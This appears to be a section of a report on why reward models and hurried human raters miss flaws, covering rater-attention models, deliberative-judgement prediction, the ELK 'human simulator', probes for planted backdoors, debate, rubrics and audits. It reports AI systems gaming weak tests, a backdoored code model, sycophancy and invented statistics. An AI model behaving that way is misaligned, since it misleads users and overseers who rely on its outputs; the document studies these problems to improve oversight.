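Raters can also miss what matters even when all the evidence is on the screen. When they split evenly between two responses, the responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to see. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes these two cases, which a Bradley-Terry model treats alike.

Xing writes the log-odds that a rater chooses one response over another as

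ℓ = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value the rater would see after careful study, β is the attention the rater gives the comparison, and η is anything else that sways the choice, such as a preference for a familiar format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, limited attention only shrinks the scores and doesn't change their order.

If β varies between pairs, the reward model can rank replies in the wrong order even when most raters choose correctly on every pair. Suppose reply A explains the ibuprofen risk fully but in technical language, reply B explains it plainly but leaves out a detail, and reply C says the drugs are safe together. After careful study, everyone would rank them A, B, C. In a hurry, 55% of raters prefer A to B, and only 55% prefer A to C because the technical language is hard to follow, but 90% prefer B to C. If each pair is compared equally often, B's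 shares of wins add up to 1.35 and A's to 1.10, so the reward model ranks B first, as a Borda count would. Xing gives a similar three-item example. Dividing the raters into groups with separate reward models wouldn't help, because they would all agree after careful study.

Collecting more labels is an expensive solution. The number needed to tell which of two responses is better grows in proportion to 1/(βΔ)², so if attention (β) falls to a tenth of its level, developers need about a hundred times as many labels. If β is zero, no number is enough. If η favours the worse response strongly enough to outweigh the difference that raters notice, extra labels only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. Developers also can't tell from the labels alone whether βΔ is small because the responses are close or because raters aren't noticing the difference.

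Some indirect evidence supports this account. In votes on Chatbot Arena, Xing found more cycles in people's preferences than sampling noise would explain. Varying attention could cause such cycles, but so could voters who want different things. In a separate set of visual comparisons, response times contained information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not. Developers could therefore record how long raters take as well as what they choose, though comparing images is very different from checking medical advice.

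### Predicting considered answers

Developers could instead try to predict the answer a person would give after careful study, but each label might take hours to produce. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested whether many quick answers could make up for having only a few slow ones.

They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. One task was to judge Fermi comparisons, which require rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. The other was to judge whether statements about US politics were true, with web search allowed. People gave a probability after 15 seconds on a Fermi question or 30 seconds on a political claim, then could revise it twice. They gave their final answer after up to about four minutes on Fermi questions and eight on political claims.

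Algorithms then had to predict final answers that the researchers had held back. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Method of prediction | Political claims | Fermi comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, with all the slow answers in the training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm, with slow answers for about 3% of the training data | 0.127 | 0.112 |
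| Predict full confidence in the right answer | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Predict people's average confidence, given the right answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The quick answers were useful. With nearly all the slow answers removed from the training data, the best algorithm still kept about two-thirds of its advantage over always predicting 50%. But that advantage was small to begin with. Even on Fermi comparisons, with all the slow answers included in the training data, a typical prediction was off by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%.

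Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had serious limitations. People's slow answers were more accurate than their quick ones, but by less than the team had hoped. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, so the algorithms couldn't learn much about individuals. The dataset also had fewer than 2,500 questions per task, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn from the wording. On both tasks, a method that used neither the question's wording nor the person's identity was among the best.

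Current language models draw on a great deal of knowledge, which should help with wording, but there are still too few tasks on which careful study changes people's minds. The passages that Wen and colleagues used might be a better test, because people often misjudged the answers in three minutes, while others with no time limit could establish the right ones. Recent comparisons between language models and people have mostly used ordinary labels. A model that matches those labels well might still be poor at predicting what the same people would say after studying the question for an afternoon.

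Another approach is to predict the small steps of a person's reasoning. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed this as part of iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to answer alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. Because a person can't split questions and combine answers for every training question, a second model learns to predict how the person would do both.

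This human predictor imitates steps that a person can do well, whereas a reward model may have to predict a verdict on work that the person can't assess. But small errors can build up over many steps, and some questions may not divide into parts that one person can handle. The original experiments used algorithmic problems and replaced the person with a program, so they are weak evidence about human reasoning.

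### Predicting what a person would say

The results of Evans and colleagues also show that the right answer can be a poor predictor of people's judgements. Predicting that people would always give the right answer with full confidence was less accurate than always predicting 50%. On Fermi comparisons, other people's answers were more useful for prediction than the right answers.

The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates a problem for oversight with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's cameras will show. Its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

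Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. One translates the information in the system into an honest answer. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would conclude from the camera images and gives that as its answer. If a thief took the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the honest reporter would answer that the diamond was gone, and the human simulator would answer that it was still there. If people judged every training case correctly, nothing in the training data favours the honest reporter.

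A reward model is meant to simulate human raters by predicting what they would say. This becomes a problem when developers treat its score as a measure of whether the work is good. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described getting an honest answer, rather than a prediction of what raters would say, as an unsolved problem.

Wen and colleagues tried one possible solution, a probe meant to detect from a language model's internal activity whether its output is wrong. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, the probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance. On their own models it did no better than chance. Those models may not have represented their errors at all, or not in a form the probe could detect. Either way, success at detecting a planted fault is poor evidence that a probe will detect faults that arise in ordinary training.

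### Supports for predicted judgement

Checking outcomes directly has the clearest evidence in its favour. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, accuracy rose and raters approved fewer wrong answers. But the two simple tests in their main programming experiment also checked outcomes, and training produced programs that passed them while failing others in the benchmark, which had 34 tests per problem on average. Checking outcomes therefore works well if the checks cover most of what matters, which is much easier to achieve for a sorting program than for medical advice.

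A language model can help raters notice more by pointing out possible errors, writing test cases or dividing the work into smaller parts. This kind of help, together with a search engine, made the Skywork raters' labels more useful. In Xing's terms, assistance helps if it raises β on the comparisons where raters miss something important. Choosing which pairs to label can't replace assistance if raters would still miss the same things. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that shares the policy's mistakes would probably miss many of them too.

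In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its proponents hope that people will recognise a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. An opponent could have told the raters that a statistic in the reading model's argument was invented, which they could have checked quickly. It is less clear that debate would help when a log leaves out the relevant event, unless the opponent can see more than the rater. A persuasive debater could also mislead the person deciding.

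Written rubrics limit what a reward can depend on. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by introducing gender bias into preference labels. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while a reward built from written criteria passed much less of it on to the trained model. More generally, when labels are biased, information that helps a model predict them can make it worse at predicting what the developers care about. A rubric may therefore agree with raters less often and still be a better guide to what the developers care about. But someone has to choose the criteria, and a language model usually has to score them. Gaebler and colleagues kept criteria that their grader could score consistently from the information available, so a rubric like theirs doesn't solve the problem of work that neither the grader nor a person can assess.

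Audits let people examine selected outputs in more detail, including the actions behind them. They can find problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the repeated goodbyes of Meta's chatbots. But someone also needs the authority to act on the findings. OpenAI, for example, released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts.

In their own accounts from 2025 and 2026, Meta and OpenAI describe users' reactions, or predictions of them, as one of several training signals, and Meta's researchers still rely on live experiments before a launch. These accounts omit much about how the companies train their systems, but the uses they describe do not come close to replacing human oversight.

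### Where imperfect prediction is still useful

The case for using predicted judgements is strongest on tasks that people judge well. Readers can tell whether a summary is clear or a list is easy to follow, and more time would rarely change their minds. A reward model can extend those judgements to far more outputs than people could read. Its mistakes also do little harm when two responses are close in quality, because the worse one is nearly as good.

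A reward model can also help people decide which outputs to review. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 have a serious fault, and people have time to read 5,000. If they choose at random, they will see about 50 of the faulty ones. If they read the 5,000 that the reward model scores lowest, and these include 60% of the faulty outputs, they will see 600. The reward model can be wrong about many individual outputs and still help reviewers see twelve times as many faulty ones, because a person makes the final judgement.

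This works less well if the policy has trained on the same reward model, because training removes the faults that score badly and leaves those that score well. Developers can reduce the problem by using a separate model to select outputs for review, and by having people read a random sample as well. If reviewers find no faults in 300 random outputs, the developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs are faulty, assuming the reviewers recognise every fault. If the reviewers approved 48% of faulty outputs, as the raters did with wrong programs after training, that limit would rise to about 1.9%. If they couldn't recognise a certain kind of fault at all, a clean sample of any size would give no evidence of how common it was.
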